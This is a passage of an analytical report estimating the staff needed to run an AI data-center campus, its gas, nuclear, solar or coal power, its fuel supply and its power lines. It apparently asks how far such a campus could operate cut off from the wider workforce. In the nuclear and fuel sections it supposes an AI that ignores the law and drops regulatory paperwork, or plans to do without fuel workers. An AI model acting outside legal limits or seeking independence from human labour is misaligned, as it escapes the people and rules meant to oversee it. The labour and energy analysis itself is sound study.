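People appear to do most of this work in 2026. Oracle plans to start hiring about 1,500 people in New Mexico in 2027 and to train technicians there in a 12-week course that requires no experience (Pitcock). It would have less reason to do so if it expected robots to take over the work on the racks soon.

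Software has advanced further than robots, but mostly in monitoring equipment. Donnellan and colleagues found that operators trust AI most with low-risk tasks such as analyzing sensor data and predicting when a part will need maintenance. In 2020, more than a third of the managers in Uptime's survey thought AI would reduce their operations staff within five years, but a larger share expected no effect. Hiring has since become harder, although AI could have reduced the need for staff in ways that are difficult to see because the industry has grown.

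Swapping trays looks like the easiest physical job to automate, because the racks are identical and the same task comes up thousands of times a year, though a robot would have to slide out a heavy tray without damaging its coolant and power connectors. Even if robots did every hardware repair, they would replace only 6 to 66 people, by the estimate above. Finding out why a breaker tripped or a chiller won't start is a different job each time, and the campus keeps people there at night to do it.

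### A crew for the reference campus

A 1-gigawatt data center would fill about seven buildings the size of Abilene's. The table shows a lean crew that could keep them running for years using spares. It assumes that each round-the-clock position takes five people, and the split between jobs is a judgment-based estimate.

| Work | Round-the-clock positions | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | 2 | 10 |
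| Electrical and mechanical engineers, one per building | 7 | 35 |
| Urgent server and network faults | 2 | 10 |
| Security at the gate | 1 | 5 |
| Server, chip and cable repairs by day | – | 30 |
| Upkeep of cooling (30) and electrical equipment (15) | – | 45 |
| Controls, water treatment, stores and management | – | 15 |
| Total | 12 | 150 |

This crew has 12 people on site at night. Microsoft's much smaller site in Sydney had three on the night its chillers stopped, and seven afterward. With only one engineer in each building, a fault that hit several buildings at once could shut down part of the campus for hours. For a short time, the campus could put off the daytime work and fill the 12 positions with 24 to 30 people on 12-hour shifts.

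The high figure is 1,000, the forecast for the 1-gigawatt site in Wisconsin. Oracle's rate for Shackelford would give 1,140, but that rate may include the gas plant's crew. The reference campus therefore needs between 150 and 1,000 people, not counting power plant workers. The 300 people expected at Abilene suggest the true number is closer to the low end.

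## How many people does it take to run each kind of power plant?

A gas plant that powers the reference campus needs roughly 50 to 150 people, probably fewer than the data center itself. A nuclear plant with the same output needs 500 to 800. Solar panels with batteries fall in between. They have no fuel to handle, but they cover a huge area.

### Jobs per gigawatt

Private companies in the United States employed 161,100 people in electricity generation in December 2025, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics article. The count covers everyone on the payroll of a generating business, including accountants, but leaves out contractors employed by other firms and federal and city employees.

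Plants can be compared by jobs per gigawatt of capacity, the most power they can supply at once, or by jobs per gigawatt of average output. Average output is lower than capacity because plants sometimes stand idle or lack wind, water or sun. The Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* puts US capacity at 1,281 gigawatts and generation in 2025 at 4,429 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 506 gigawatts.

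EIA's *Electricity in the United States* provides the output figures for coal and gas plants, *Industry Data* from EEI, a trade group of utilities, provides those for nuclear and hydro, and OK Energy Today's *Wind/solar generated 17% of US electricity in 2025* (2026) provides those for wind and solar. The two rows for lean gas crews are estimates built up from tasks, as explained in the last part of this section.

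| Kind of plant | US jobs, December 2025 | People per GW of capacity | People per GW of average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 37,200 | 380–420 | 410–460 |
| Coal | 37,000–50,000 (estimate) | 220–290 | 440–580 |
| Gas, all types | 25,000–37,000 (estimate) | 50–75 | 120–180 |
| Combined-cycle gas, lean crew | – | about 50 | about 50 if always running |
| On-site gas turbines, lean crew | – | about 70 | about 70 if always running |
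| Hydro | 8,000 | 100–400 | 290–1,150 |
| Wind | 15,000 | 100 | 280 |
| Solar, without batteries | 16,900 | 110 | 500 |

For a gas plant serving an AI campus, the number of workers per gigawatt of capacity is a better guide to staffing than the number per gigawatt of average output. US gas plants average only about 40 percent of their capacity because many run only when demand is high, and their crews stay on the payroll in between. A plant serving a campus would run nearly all the time with much the same crew. For wind and solar, the number per gigawatt of average output matters more, because wind and sunlight limit how much they can generate regardless of demand.

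The hydro range is wide because the 8,000 workers counted are employed by private companies, which own only about a quarter of US hydropower capacity. Dividing the workers by all US capacity gives 100 people per gigawatt, which is too low. Dividing by only the private capacity gives 400, which may be too high for the whole country, since the biggest dams are mostly public and need fewer people per gigawatt. Publicly owned reactors, such as the seven that the Tennessee Valley Authority runs, make the nuclear figures uncertain too, but much less so.

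The Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) gives a higher total for utility generation, 192,000 workers. That total includes people who supply steam and chilled air, and some of the difference may come from public plants. Adding the whole difference to the table would raise the average rate by only about a fifth.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also calculates 192 jobs per nuclear "establishment," compared with 39 for fossil fuels, 17 for wind, 12 for hydro and 6 for solar. These averages are not plant crew sizes. At 192 jobs each, the nuclear industry's workforce would fill about 194 establishments, but the country has fewer than 60 nuclear plants, so many of the establishments must be offices or other separate workplaces.

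### Splitting coal from gas

The official figures combine coal and gas workers, at 74,900 people for about 683 gigawatts, or 110 per gigawatt. If a coal plant needs three to six times as many people per gigawatt as a gas plant, coal needs 220 to 290 people per gigawatt and gas needs 50 to 75. The multiple is a guess, but doubling it from three to six lowers the gas estimate by only about 25 people per gigawatt.

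Job losses from plant closures roughly fit the low end of the estimate for coal. The number of coal plants owned by US utilities fell by 49 percent between 2014 and 2024, and total coal capacity fell by about 125 gigawatts. Fossil-fuel employment fell by 21,400 over the same decade, or about 170 jobs per gigawatt of coal closed. New gas plants added some jobs, so the loss per gigawatt of coal was higher, perhaps a little over 200.

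A coal plant needs more people than a gas plant because coal is a solid. A 1-gigawatt coal plant running at full power burns more than 10,000 tons a day. Workers unload trains, keep the bunkers full, and maintain the mills that grind the coal to powder. The plant also has to dispose of hundreds of tons of ash a day and clean sulfur out of the exhaust. Gas arrives through a pipe and leaves no ash, and the people who drill for it work for other companies.

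Wind and solar plants, by contrast, use simple machines but need many of them. Supplying an average of 1 gigawatt takes about 2.9 gigawatts of wind turbines, or nearly 1,000 machines of 3 megawatts each. At the rate Malyi and colleagues found, the fleet would have about 16 maintenance records a day. If each record represents a full day's work for two technicians, the fleet needs about 50 technicians, plus drivers, planners and people who look after the substations.

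That is well below the 280 people in the table. Some of the difference is routine servicing, and some is probably office staff at companies that are still growing. Wind employment more than doubled between January 2020 and December 2025, and firms planning new wind farms need people who play no part in running the old ones. The same may be true of solar, where employment more than quadrupled. The official rates for both are therefore better used as upper estimates than as the size of a lean crew.

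### Guards, chemists and rulebooks

A nuclear plant resembles a coal plant from the turbine onward and needs no daily fuel deliveries, but its staff is large, mainly because an accident could be so serious. Federal rules require a security plan, an emergency plan, a quality assurance program and continuing training for operators. Independent reviewers must check the security and emergency plans at least every two years, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

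According to FindLaw, a legal reference site, the rules also require formal training for unlicensed operators, shift supervisors, technical advisors, instrument technicians, and electrical and mechanical maintenance workers. Unlicensed operators walk through the plant, read local gauges and open valves by hand. Radiation protection technicians check where people can safely work, and chemists watch for impurities that would corrode the pipes.

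Some of these jobs depend on policy. In June 2026 the NRC (2026), the US nuclear regulator, proposed replacing its detailed security requirements with more flexible ones based on performance. Plants might then need fewer guards. An AI that ignored the law could also drop much of the paperwork, but it would still need people to maintain the pumps and valves, because a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down.

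### The legal minimum in a reactor control room

An NRC rule published in 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, sets the minimum number of licensed operators that most US reactors must have on site during each shift. The rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), requires some of them to be senior operators, who hold a higher license and direct the others.

A site with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. The table multiplies the minimums for running reactors by five people per position to get headcounts.

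| Running reactors | Control rooms | Licensed operators per shift | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 35 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 50 |

Even when it is shut down for refueling, a single reactor needs two licensed operators per shift, or ten people across all shifts. A second reactor that shares its control room adds only one position.

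These numbers are small compared with a plant's whole staff, since twenty people are about 5 percent of the roughly 400 who work in nuclear generation for each gigawatt. The country's 5,200 reactor operators come to about 55 per reactor, which is more than the law requires. Some probably fill extra posts on each shift, and others are in training or planning maintenance. Even so, operators are only about one in seven of the industry's workers, so an AI that could do everything a control room operator does would leave at least six-sevenths of a nuclear plant's jobs unaffected.

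The minimum may change. A presidential order gave the NRC until November 23, 2026, to overhaul its rules (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). A newer licensing route, Part 53, already lets some applicants propose their own numbers in a staffing plan. The plan must also explain how the crew can reach someone with engineering expertise in situations that their training and procedures don't cover (eCFR). Oklo, which designs small reactors, distinguishes between the staff of each site and a support staff for its whole fleet.

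### One operator for many plants

Remote operation saves the most people where plants are small and numerous. For example, Ontario Hydro planned to run 26 hydro units with one remote operator on duty. Staffing that position around the clock takes five people, whereas giving each unit its own operator would take 130.

The saving is smaller once travel and repairs are counted. If each unit's planned weekly visit takes two people one day, the visits add about 12 full-time workers, for a total of 17. The saving shrinks further because few small plants would have had someone there all night. If each took 80 hours of operator time a week, the conference delegate's figure, the 26 units would need about 61 people, and remote operation would cut the staff by roughly 70 percent instead of 87.

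Operators in one control center already monitor many wind or solar farms remotely. Large plants have less to gain from remote control because control-room operators are a small part of their staff. At a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the exhaust heat to make steam for another, moving two control positions elsewhere would take ten people off the site, but it would reduce the total staff only if the remote operators ran several plants at once. Reactors covered by the 1983 rule cannot legally be controlled remotely because a licensed operator must be present at the controls.

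Remote operation also depends on a working data link. Running a plant remotely makes little difference to the number of mechanics needed, because they have to go to the broken machine.

### Visiting crews

A plant's permanent staff is too small for its biggest jobs. Reactors typically shut down for about a month every 18 to 24 months to refuel. Workers open the reactor vessel, replace about a third of the fuel underwater, inspect welds, and overhaul pumps and turbines that they can't reach while the plant is running. Several hundred to more than 1,000 temporary workers come for the outage, including crane operators, welders, inspectors and fuel handlers. The rules require a senior operator with no other duties to directly supervise the movement of fuel.

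If 1,000 people work 60 hours a week for a month, the job takes about 260,000 hours. Spread over 18 months, that equals about 100 full-time workers. These specialists travel between plants, mostly in spring and fall when electricity demand is low.

A campus cut off from the rest of the industry could not borrow them. Its 400 permanent workers might do the refueling instead, if they had the right skills. Working 60 hours a week, they would need about two and a half months, during which the reactor would generate no power. A smaller workforce can therefore do the same job more slowly, unless it is too small for the lifts and inspections that need a full team at once.

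Operators can delay refueling by only some weeks, or perhaps a couple of months, by letting the reactor run at gradually falling power when the fuel is nearly spent.

Gas turbine overhauls are easier to postpone. Manufacturers generally call for an inspection of the hottest parts after about 24,000 to 32,000 hours, or three to four years of constant running, and a full overhaul after roughly twice as long. A turbine can keep running past the due date, but cracks in its blades keep growing, and a blade that breaks loose can wreck the machine. Delaying the work by a few months may do no harm, but delaying it by years risks this kind of failure.

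A 1-gigawatt combined-cycle plant might have two large gas turbines and one steam turbine. If each needs 50 specialists for four weeks every three years, the plant has one overhaul a year. That takes about 12,000 hours of labor, or a year's work for seven full-time workers. The crew size is an assumption, but doubling it would add only seven more workers. The same 50 people could overhaul about ten turbines a year, enough for ten campuses. A lone campus would have to keep most of them on hand all year for one month of work, unless it trained its own mechanics to do the overhaul more slowly.

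According to *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, the campus has 360 megawatts of gas turbines on site, including five small GE Vernova machines derived from aircraft engines. Crusoe has ordered 29 of these machines in all, with a total capacity of nearly 1 gigawatt, but hasn't said where all of them will go.

A crew can lift such an engine out, put in a spare and send the old one to a workshop, so the plant loses only one small unit for a few days. The reference campus would need about 30 engines running at once. If each needs shop work every three years, the crew would swap one about every five weeks. Assuming 4,000 hours of work per engine, the workshop needs 23 people. Compared with two or three big turbines, many small ones make a sudden loss of all power less likely but create more routine work.

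### Powering the reference campus

A lean combined-cycle plant could have two positions in the control room and two outside, which would take 20 people to fill across all shifts. Another 15 mechanics, electricians and instrument technicians would work mostly by day, and five more people would handle water chemistry, stores and management. Seven more for overhauls bring the total to 47, or about 50. A plant with 30 small turbines might need 20 shift operators, 20 maintenance workers and five others, and workshop staff would bring the total to about 70.

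The high figure for gas is 150 people. It is based on 1.3 gigawatts of turbines, so that the campus can keep running during overhauls, and on the official average of 110 people per gigawatt for coal and gas plants combined. The figure is probably too high because coal plants raise the average, but it allows for company staff and for jobs not included in the lean crew.

The nuclear power figure of 500 people consists of 400 permanent workers and the equivalent of 100 visiting workers. The high figure of 800 allows for guards who work for outside contractors, and for a site with only one reactor, which can't share its guards, trainers and engineers with a second. A single-reactor site would also need another source of power for about a month each time it refueled.

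Solar power needs 4 gigawatts of panels, covering roughly 100 square kilometers, and 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries. A lean crew might have 80 field technicians, or one for every 50 megawatts, and 20 people to mow grass and clean panels. The batteries would fill about 4,000 containers at 4 megawatt-hours each. Checking each container's cooling and connections twice a year would take nearly 20 people, if each check takes two people two hours. Another 10 people in the control room and 20 in stores and management bring the total to 150.

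At the official solar rate, the panels alone would need 450 people, and the batteries might need another 50, for a total of 500. Spare parts may matter more than the number of staff, since more technicians would do little to shorten the months-long inverter repairs that Wei and colleagues recorded.

| Power supply for the reference campus | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 50 | 150 |
| Nuclear | 500 | 800 |
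| Solar with batteries | 150 | 500 |

These crews operate and maintain the plants but do not produce fuel, run the wider grid or make replacement machines.

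## How many people supply the fuel?

A gas plant for the reference campus burns about 173 million cubic feet of gas a day. Producing and delivering that gas takes roughly 125 to 370 people, which is probably more than it takes to run the plant. Coal takes two to three times as many people as gas, and nuclear fuel takes perhaps 90 to 210. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel, but factory workers have to make replacements for those that wear out.

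### From the drilling rig to the pipeline

A drilling crew bores down to the rock that holds the gas, often turns the drill sideways to follow the layer, and lines the hole with steel pipe and cement. In shale, a second crew then pumps in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock. After that, a well needs little attention, and one worker can drive a route that covers dozens of wells. Beyond the processing plant, compressor stations push the gas down the pipeline. Controllers can start many of them remotely, but mechanics have to travel to the ones that break.

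Official figures count gas and oil workers together. The Department of Energy counts 405,000 people in fuel extraction in 2025. Roughly 65,000 of them mine coal, which leaves about 340,000 in oil and gas. Worldwide, about two-thirds of the 12.4 million people in oil and gas supply work in oil, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Oil Review Middle East's *Oil and gas employment continues to rise*. If the US split is the same, about 113,000 Americans extract gas. Another 57,800 people run oil and gas pipelines. If half of them work with gas, the total is about 142,000 gas workers.

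Most of the gas these workers supply is not used in power plants. The United States produced 39 trillion cubic feet in 2025, or 107 billion a day, according to JPT's *US Sets Record for Energy Production in 2025*. EIA's *U.S. natural gas consumption set a monthly and yearly record in 2025* (2026) reports that power plants burned 35.8 billion a day. Homes and businesses used 23.2 billion a day, industry used 23.6 billion, and much of the rest was exported.

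### From the mine to the train

At a surface mine, crews blast and clear the rock above the coal, then load the coal into trucks. Longwall mines produce the largest share of underground coal, using a cutting machine that runs back and forth along the coal face under a row of moving roof supports. The National Mining Association's *Most Requested Coal Statistics 2024* (2025) reports 44,060 mine employees, or 66,818 workers including contractors. They produced 513 million short tons (2,000 pounds each) in 2024. Power plants burned 373 million tons, and 108 million tons were exported.

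That coal generated 648 billion kilowatt-hours, according to Electrical Contractor's *EIA Report Shows Continued Shift in Energy Sources, Rising Energy Prices*. The table shows the number of workers divided by the electricity generated, after removing the share of fuel that went elsewhere.

| | Gas, 2025 | Coal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in extraction and gas pipelines | 142,000 | 66,800 |
| Share of output burned for US electricity | 35.8 ÷ 107 = 33% | 373 ÷ 513 = 73% |
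| Workers supplying power plants | 47,500 | 48,700 |
| Average electricity generated | 207 GW | 74 GW |
| Workers per GW | 230 | 660 |

Almost equal numbers of people supply the two kinds of plant, but the gas workers support nearly three times as much electricity.

The gas estimate of 230 depends heavily on the split with oil. It would rise to 370 if half the extraction workers and all the pipeline workers were counted under gas. The estimate also leaves out most of the people in gas transmission and distribution. They number roughly 260,000, based on the growth of 12,500 jobs, or 5 percent, reported in MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew*. Counting them all would more than double the estimate, but many of them build new pipelines or maintain the pipes to homes, work that a campus doesn't need.

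The same calculation for the whole world gives a much larger number, about 2,100 people per gigawatt. It counts a third of the IEA's 12.4 million, or about 4 million people, as gas workers, and assumes that 40 percent of the world's gas goes to power plants and generates 6.8 trillion kilowatt-hours a year. The IEA's count covers more kinds of work, including local distribution, so the ninefold difference from the US rate does not mean that foreign gas fields need nine times as many people. But it suggests that the US rate is not a reliable way to estimate how many people other countries employ.

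Adding up the tasks also suggests that about 125 people could run a lean gas supply for one campus. The campus burns about 63 billion cubic feet a year. If a good shale well yields 12 billion cubic feet over its life, crews have to drill about five new wells a year. If 50 people work 84 hours a week for six weeks on each well, the wells take 126,000 hours of work a year, or about 70 full-time workers. Another 10 people could look after the producing wells, 25 could run a processing plant, 10 could maintain compressors and 10 could fill two positions in a pipeline control room. Small turbines like those at Abilene burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant, so supplying them would take somewhat more people.

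The coal figure of 660 is an average across regions where output per worker differs widely. Figures from EIA's *Annual Coal Report 2024* and the National Mining Association work out to about 28,000 tons per mine employee in the West and 5,800 in Appalachia. Western mines are mostly big surface pits with thick seams, while Appalachia has more underground mines. Much of Appalachia's coal also goes to steelmakers and foreign buyers, so the national average overstates the labor needed to mine coal for US electricity.

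A gigawatt of coal power takes about 5 million tons of coal a year, or about one trainload a day. About 200 employees at western mines could supply it, or 300 people including contractors, allowing for the lower energy content of western coal. If a two-person crew works the equivalent of eight 12-hour shifts per round trip, the trains need 40 people, and repairing track, cars and locomotives might bring that to 100. The total for coal is then 400 people with western mines and 760 with mines at the national average.

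### From uranium ore to fuel assemblies

Many US uranium producers dissolve the uranium underground instead of digging it out. They pump a solution through wells, bring the dissolved uranium up and dry it into a concentrate. A conversion plant turns the concentrate into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium atoms that split easily. Workers at a fuel plant then press the uranium into pellets, seal them in metal tubes and bundle the tubes into assemblies.

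US uranium production took 711 person-years of work in 2025, according to EIA's *Domestic Uranium Production Report* (2026). US nuclear plants generated an average of 91 gigawatts, so domestic production employed about 8 people per gigawatt. The full number is far higher, because only 7 percent of the uranium delivered to US plants that year came from the United States. Canada supplied 32 percent, Kazakhstan 28 percent and Australia 15 percent, according to Johnson, an analyst at the EIA.

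Dividing the number of workers by the amount of uranium produced gives a better estimate. A 1-gigawatt reactor needs roughly 500,000 pounds of concentrate a year, so the 2.1 million pounds produced in 2025 would supply about four reactors, with 170 uranium workers for each. The same method gives nearly 400 for 2024, when the industry used 506 person-years of labor and produced only 657,000 pounds. Some of these people were exploring, drilling or restarting idle sites, so even 170 is probably high for an established mine. Canada's richest mines may need fewer than 50 workers per reactor.

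Conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication might add 40 people per gigawatt. This is a guess, based on plants with a few hundred to about a thousand workers that each supply dozens of reactors. Adding these 40 people brings the total for nuclear fuel to between 90 and 210.

If a single campus were the only customer left, it would still need a whole plant for each step of making nuclear fuel, with at least several hundred people, even if it used only a thirtieth of the enrichment plant's capacity. A gas supply is much easier to shrink, because a crew can drill five wells a year instead of fifty.

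### How long the fuel lasts

Gas already in the pipelines lasts only 1 to 3 days, but underground storage typically holds nearly 4 trillion cubic feet at the start of winter and about half as much at the end. When full, it could supply all US consumption for about six weeks, or power plants alone for more than three months. It could supply the reference campus alone for more than 60 years, if people kept the storage wells and compressors working.

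Existing gas wells also keep flowing when drilling stops. Output from shale wells falls fastest when the wells are new, so US gas production might fall by a third in the first year and by 15 percent a year after that. At those rates, production would stay above what power plants burn today for about five years if homes, industry and foreign buyers took none of it. The 70 drilling and fracturing workers in the lean crew could therefore stop work for a long time, but most of the other 55 are needed from the first week.

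Power plants' coal stocks would last about three months, but workers still have to move coal from the pile into the plant every day. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) lists stocks of 102 million tons in August 2026. That is 100 days' supply at the rate plants burned coal in 2024, or about 85 days at the higher rate implied by coal plants' output in 2025. Stocks were larger at the end of 2024, at about 130 days' supply.

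Reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, so if fuel production stopped, the average reactor could run for another 9 to 12 months. Nuclear fuel is also the easiest kind to stockpile. Ten years' supply for a 1-gigawatt reactor contains about 250 tons of uranium, while a coal plant of that size burns 50 million tons of coal in the same time. An AI planning to do without fuel workers could order the fuel assemblies in advance, but it would still need crews to load them.

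### Factories in place of mines

For solar power, the work equivalent to supplying fuel is making replacement panels and batteries. If the campus's 4 gigawatts of panels last 30 years, factories have to make about 133 megawatts of replacements a year. The 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries wear out sooner. If they last 15 years, factories have to make about 1.1 gigawatt-hours of replacements a year.

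Employment statistics are little help in estimating how many people this takes. The Department of Energy does not count workers who make polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, or the aluminum for their frames. The IEA found that jobs in electric-vehicle and battery manufacturing grew by nearly 800,000 worldwide in 2024, according to Technical Review Middle East's *IEA warns energy workforce faces gap*, but that figure combines car assembly with battery production.

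We can reasonably assume that it takes 500 to 1,500 workers for each gigawatt of panels made per year, from polysilicon to finished panel, and 50 to 200 for each gigawatt-hour of batteries. At those rates, the campus needs 67 to 200 people for panels and 53 to 213 for batteries, or about 120 to 410 in all. One factory making 5 gigawatts of panels a year could supply nearly 40 such campuses, so one campus would again be too small to keep a normal factory busy.

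Wind works the same way. If turbines last 25 years, a fleet averaging 1 gigawatt of output needs about 40 new 3-megawatt turbines a year. At 2,000 to 3,000 factory and supplier jobs per gigawatt of capacity made each year, making them takes about 240 to 360 people.

None of this work is urgent, because solar panels typically lose less than 1 percent of their output a year. A campus could go a decade without new panels and lose less power than a gas plant would lose in its first week without a pipeline crew.

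### Automated rigs and mines

US gas production reached a record in 2025 while gas jobs fell by 4 percent, according to NOTUS's *Energy Jobs Fell in Almost Every Sector Last Year*. Industry sources attributed part of the drop to automation and AI. Companies also merged, and nobody has separated the effect of the mergers from that of automation and AI.

Output per miner-hour at coal mines fell by 20 percent between 2017 and 2024, from 6.55 to 5.22 tons, according to the National Mining Association. Production dropped by a third, but the number of mine employees dropped by only 17 percent. A mine needs its ventilation, electrical and safety crews even when it sells less coal, which probably explains some of the decline in productivity. The trend reversed in 2025, when output rose by 4 percent and employment fell by about 5 percent, according to FRED's *Employment for Mining* (2026), a data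 series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Driverless trucks could eliminate about 40 of the 300 jobs at a western mine. A truck that runs around the clock takes five drivers, so if the mine supplying the campus used ten trucks, automation would eliminate 50 driving jobs and add perhaps five or ten for supervisors and technicians.

Automation would save less labor in drilling. Machines that handle the drill pipe might replace three workers per shift, but the campus needs a rig for only about 15 weeks a year if each well takes three weeks to drill. That saves about 7,600 hours a year, or four full-time workers out of 125. Both estimates are calculated rather than measured at working sites, and actual savings would depend on how often the machines broke down.

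### Plant and fuel workers together

The table adds fuel workers to the plant crews for the reference campus. The coal plant's crew size is the official staffing rate per gigawatt multiplied by the plant's capacity.

| Source | Plant crew | Fuel or replacement workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 50–150 | 125–370 | 175–520 |
| Solar with batteries | 150–500 | 120–410 | 270–910 |
| Nuclear | 500–800 | 90–210 | 590–1,010 |
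| Coal | 220–290 | 400–760 | 620–1,050 |

Counting only plant crews, nuclear power needs by far the most people, and coal needs about half as many. Once the workers who supply the fuel are included, such as miners and train crews, coal no longer needs fewer people than nuclear. Gas still needs the fewest, but by a smaller margin, and solar needs the next fewest. At the low end, a nuclear plant has ten times the crew of a gas plant, but only about three times as many workers when fuel is included.

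## How many people keep power lines and data cables working?

A campus that buys its power from the public grid depends on roughly 45 to 350 people to run and repair power lines and land-based data cables. A campus with its own power plant and no outside connections needs perhaps 5 to 25. It needs far fewer because staffing depends on the length of the lines and cables and the weather they are exposed to, and a power plant next to the data center needs very little line.

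### Inside a grid control room

Transmission lines carry high-voltage power over long distances, and distribution lines bring it to homes and shops at lower voltages. Across much of the United States, a regional operator directs the transmission grid, while utilities own the lines and send out the crews.

Software adjusts some generators every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency steady, and about every five minutes it sends most of the others a new output target. The operators watch for anything the software can't handle. At NYISO, which runs New York's grid, they monitor tens of thousands of data points that update every six seconds, according to Greentech Media's *New York's Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*.

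Much of the job is preparing for failures. A procedure from ERCOT (2024), the Texas grid operator, requires staff to run the system so that the worst single failure cannot set off a cascade. At least every 30 minutes, software simulates the loss of each major line and generator and lists the losses that would overload other equipment. An operator can then lower the output of one plant and raise another's, or ask a utility to switch a line.

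In *A Day in the Life of a System Operator*, ERCOT planning director Billo describes one hot evening in June 2023. At 4:30 p.m., demand was 79,226 megawatts, and wind farms were producing nearly 1,800 megawatts less than forecast. Over the next four hours, solar output fell from 11,381 megawatts to 28. The wind picked up late, some batteries ran empty, and the operators used reserves to fill the gap. The grid stayed within normal conditions all evening, but operators later told Billo that such days were stressful.

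ERCOT (2025) lists six kinds of desk in its control room, including those for line overloads, moment-to-moment balancing, contact with power plants, and links to neighboring grids. A supervisor oversees them, and ERCOT (2026) also mentions a shift engineer. With one person at each desk, that makes eight positions, which take 40 people to fill around the clock.

Other regions have similar numbers. New York's grid operator, NYISO, had 33 operators and managers at its two control centers when it housed staff at work in 2020. The Midwest's grid operator had about 80 control-room employees for 15 states and Manitoba, according to *How do you replace the retiring experts?*, an older account by Begley, a manager there.

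The size of the grid makes little difference to how many people work in the control room. Texas has 54,100 miles (87,000 kilometers) of transmission lines, according to Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at Electric Reliability?* (2025). New York has 11,000 miles, a fifth as much, but almost as many people in the control room. Revelio Labs puts ERCOT's whole staff at 1,227, so about 3 percent fill the eight positions. Many of the others plan future lines, maintain software or settle payments between buyers and sellers.

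Utilities also have control rooms. *C-67408 Regional Operator A* (2025), a job posting from the utility workers' union IBEW Local 97, describes an operator who directs switching at substations and sends out repair staff. Texas Co-op Power reports that operators at a Texas electric cooperative work 12-hour shifts, watching alarms and voltages while assigning work tickets to line technicians. One of these operators started with two monitors and now has eight.

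NERC Exam, a site that sells exam preparation, gives the only available count of certified system operators in North America, "10,000+". This roughly fits the 8,600 dispatchers in US employment statistics, because the higher count also includes Canada and probably many people who keep their certificate but no longer work shifts. Operators work almost entirely through screens and telephones, so an AI could take over their jobs much more easily than those of the crews outside.

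### Crews per 1,000 kilometers

The United States has roughly 970,000 kilometers of transmission lines and 8.9 million kilometers of distribution lines. The table divides the employment figures by these lengths.

| Workers | US jobs | Per 1,000 km of all lines | Per 1,000 km of transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line workers | 127,400 | 13 | 132 |
| Substation, powerhouse and relay technicians | 20,900 | 2 | 22 |
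| Dispatchers | 8,600 | 1 | 9 |

The last column is misleading for line workers, because most of them work on distribution. Texas has 13,710 line workers, according to America by Numbers' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers Employment & Job Outlook in Texas (2024)*, or about 160 per 1,000 kilometers of transmission. New York has 5,270, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data, or about 300 per 1,000 kilometers. New York probably has more local wiring for each kilometer of transmission, since its transmission lines are unlikely to need twice as much work as those in Texas.

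The average of 13 line workers per 1,000 kilometers of all lines is a better guide, and it falls to 9 without the 30 percent who work for construction firms. Official figures don't separate technicians who specialize in relays from those who repair transformers and breakers, and some of the 20,900 technicians work inside power plants.

### Patrols, trees and relay tests

Crews inspect lines on foot or from trucks, helicopters and drones. They look for cracked insulators, loose hardware, rusting towers and trees that have grown too close. If a two-person crew covers 10 kilometers a day, patrolling 1,000 kilometers once a year takes about one full-time worker.

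Clearing trees takes far more labor. A heavily loaded line heats up and sags, and if it comes close enough to a branch, the current jumps across. Contact with trees in Ohio helped start the 2003 blackout. US rules now require utilities to check major transmission lines for encroaching plants every year. If crews clear each stretch once every five years, and a four-person crew clears half a kilometer a day, 1,000 kilometers of line needs about eight full-time workers. Where trees grow fast enough to need cutting every two years, the same length needs about 20.

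To test a relay, technicians disconnect it from the line, feed it a current that imitates a fault, and check that it signals the circuit breaker to open on time. US rules generally allow up to six years between tests for older relays and up to 12 for digital ones that monitor themselves. The batteries that power the relays need checking every four months.

If 1,000 kilometers of transmission lines have 50 substations with 20 relays each, and two people spend a day testing each relay every six years, the relay testing and battery checks take about two full-time workers. This work is easy to postpone, but a failed relay may go unnoticed until the next fault, when it either leaves a damaged line connected or disconnects a healthy one.

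These routine jobs come to about 11 people per 1,000 kilometers. With repairs included, a lean transmission workforce might have 30 people per 1,000 kilometers, split evenly among line work, substations and tree cutting. The split is a judgment. The total is well below what employment figures suggest because it excludes the people who maintain the wires to homes.

### Thirty-one thousand poles

Hurricane Ida hit Louisiana on August 29, 2021, and cut power to about 950,000 customers of Entergy, the main utility there. It damaged or destroyed about 31,000 poles, 36,000 spans of wire and 6,000 transformers. All eight transmission lines into New Orleans failed.

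Entergy assembled about 26,000 workers from 41 states. That equals a fifth of all US line workers, although it included tree cutters, damage inspectors and support staff. Most of New Orleans had power again within about ten days, but the worst-hit coastal areas waited about a month.

If all 26,000 people worked for two weeks, the repair took about 12 days of labor per pole, including work on the wires, transformers and fallen trees. No utility keeps that many people on its payroll. Utilities lend each other crews, which works because a storm rarely hits every region at once, but an isolated workforce could not borrow crews.

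The transmission line matters more to a campus than the poles. A 100-kilometer line has about 300 towers. Suppose a storm brings down ten of them, and a crew of 20 needs three days to put up a temporary replacement for each. One crew would take a month to replace all ten, while five crews would take six days with the same total labor.

### Distance instead of megawatts

The number of workers needed to maintain a power line depends on its length and the land it crosses. Sending twice as much power down an existing line adds no towers to inspect or trees to cut. A line across dry Texas grassland needs little tree cutting, while one carrying the same power through a wet forest on a hurricane coast needs a lot.

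For a campus on a large grid, the length of transmission line is still loosely related to power demand. Texas has 87,000 kilometers of transmission lines for a record demand of 85.5 gigawatts, or about 1,000 kilometers per gigawatt. At that ratio, the reference campus's share is 1,000 kilometers of line, 30 field workers and about ten dispatchers.

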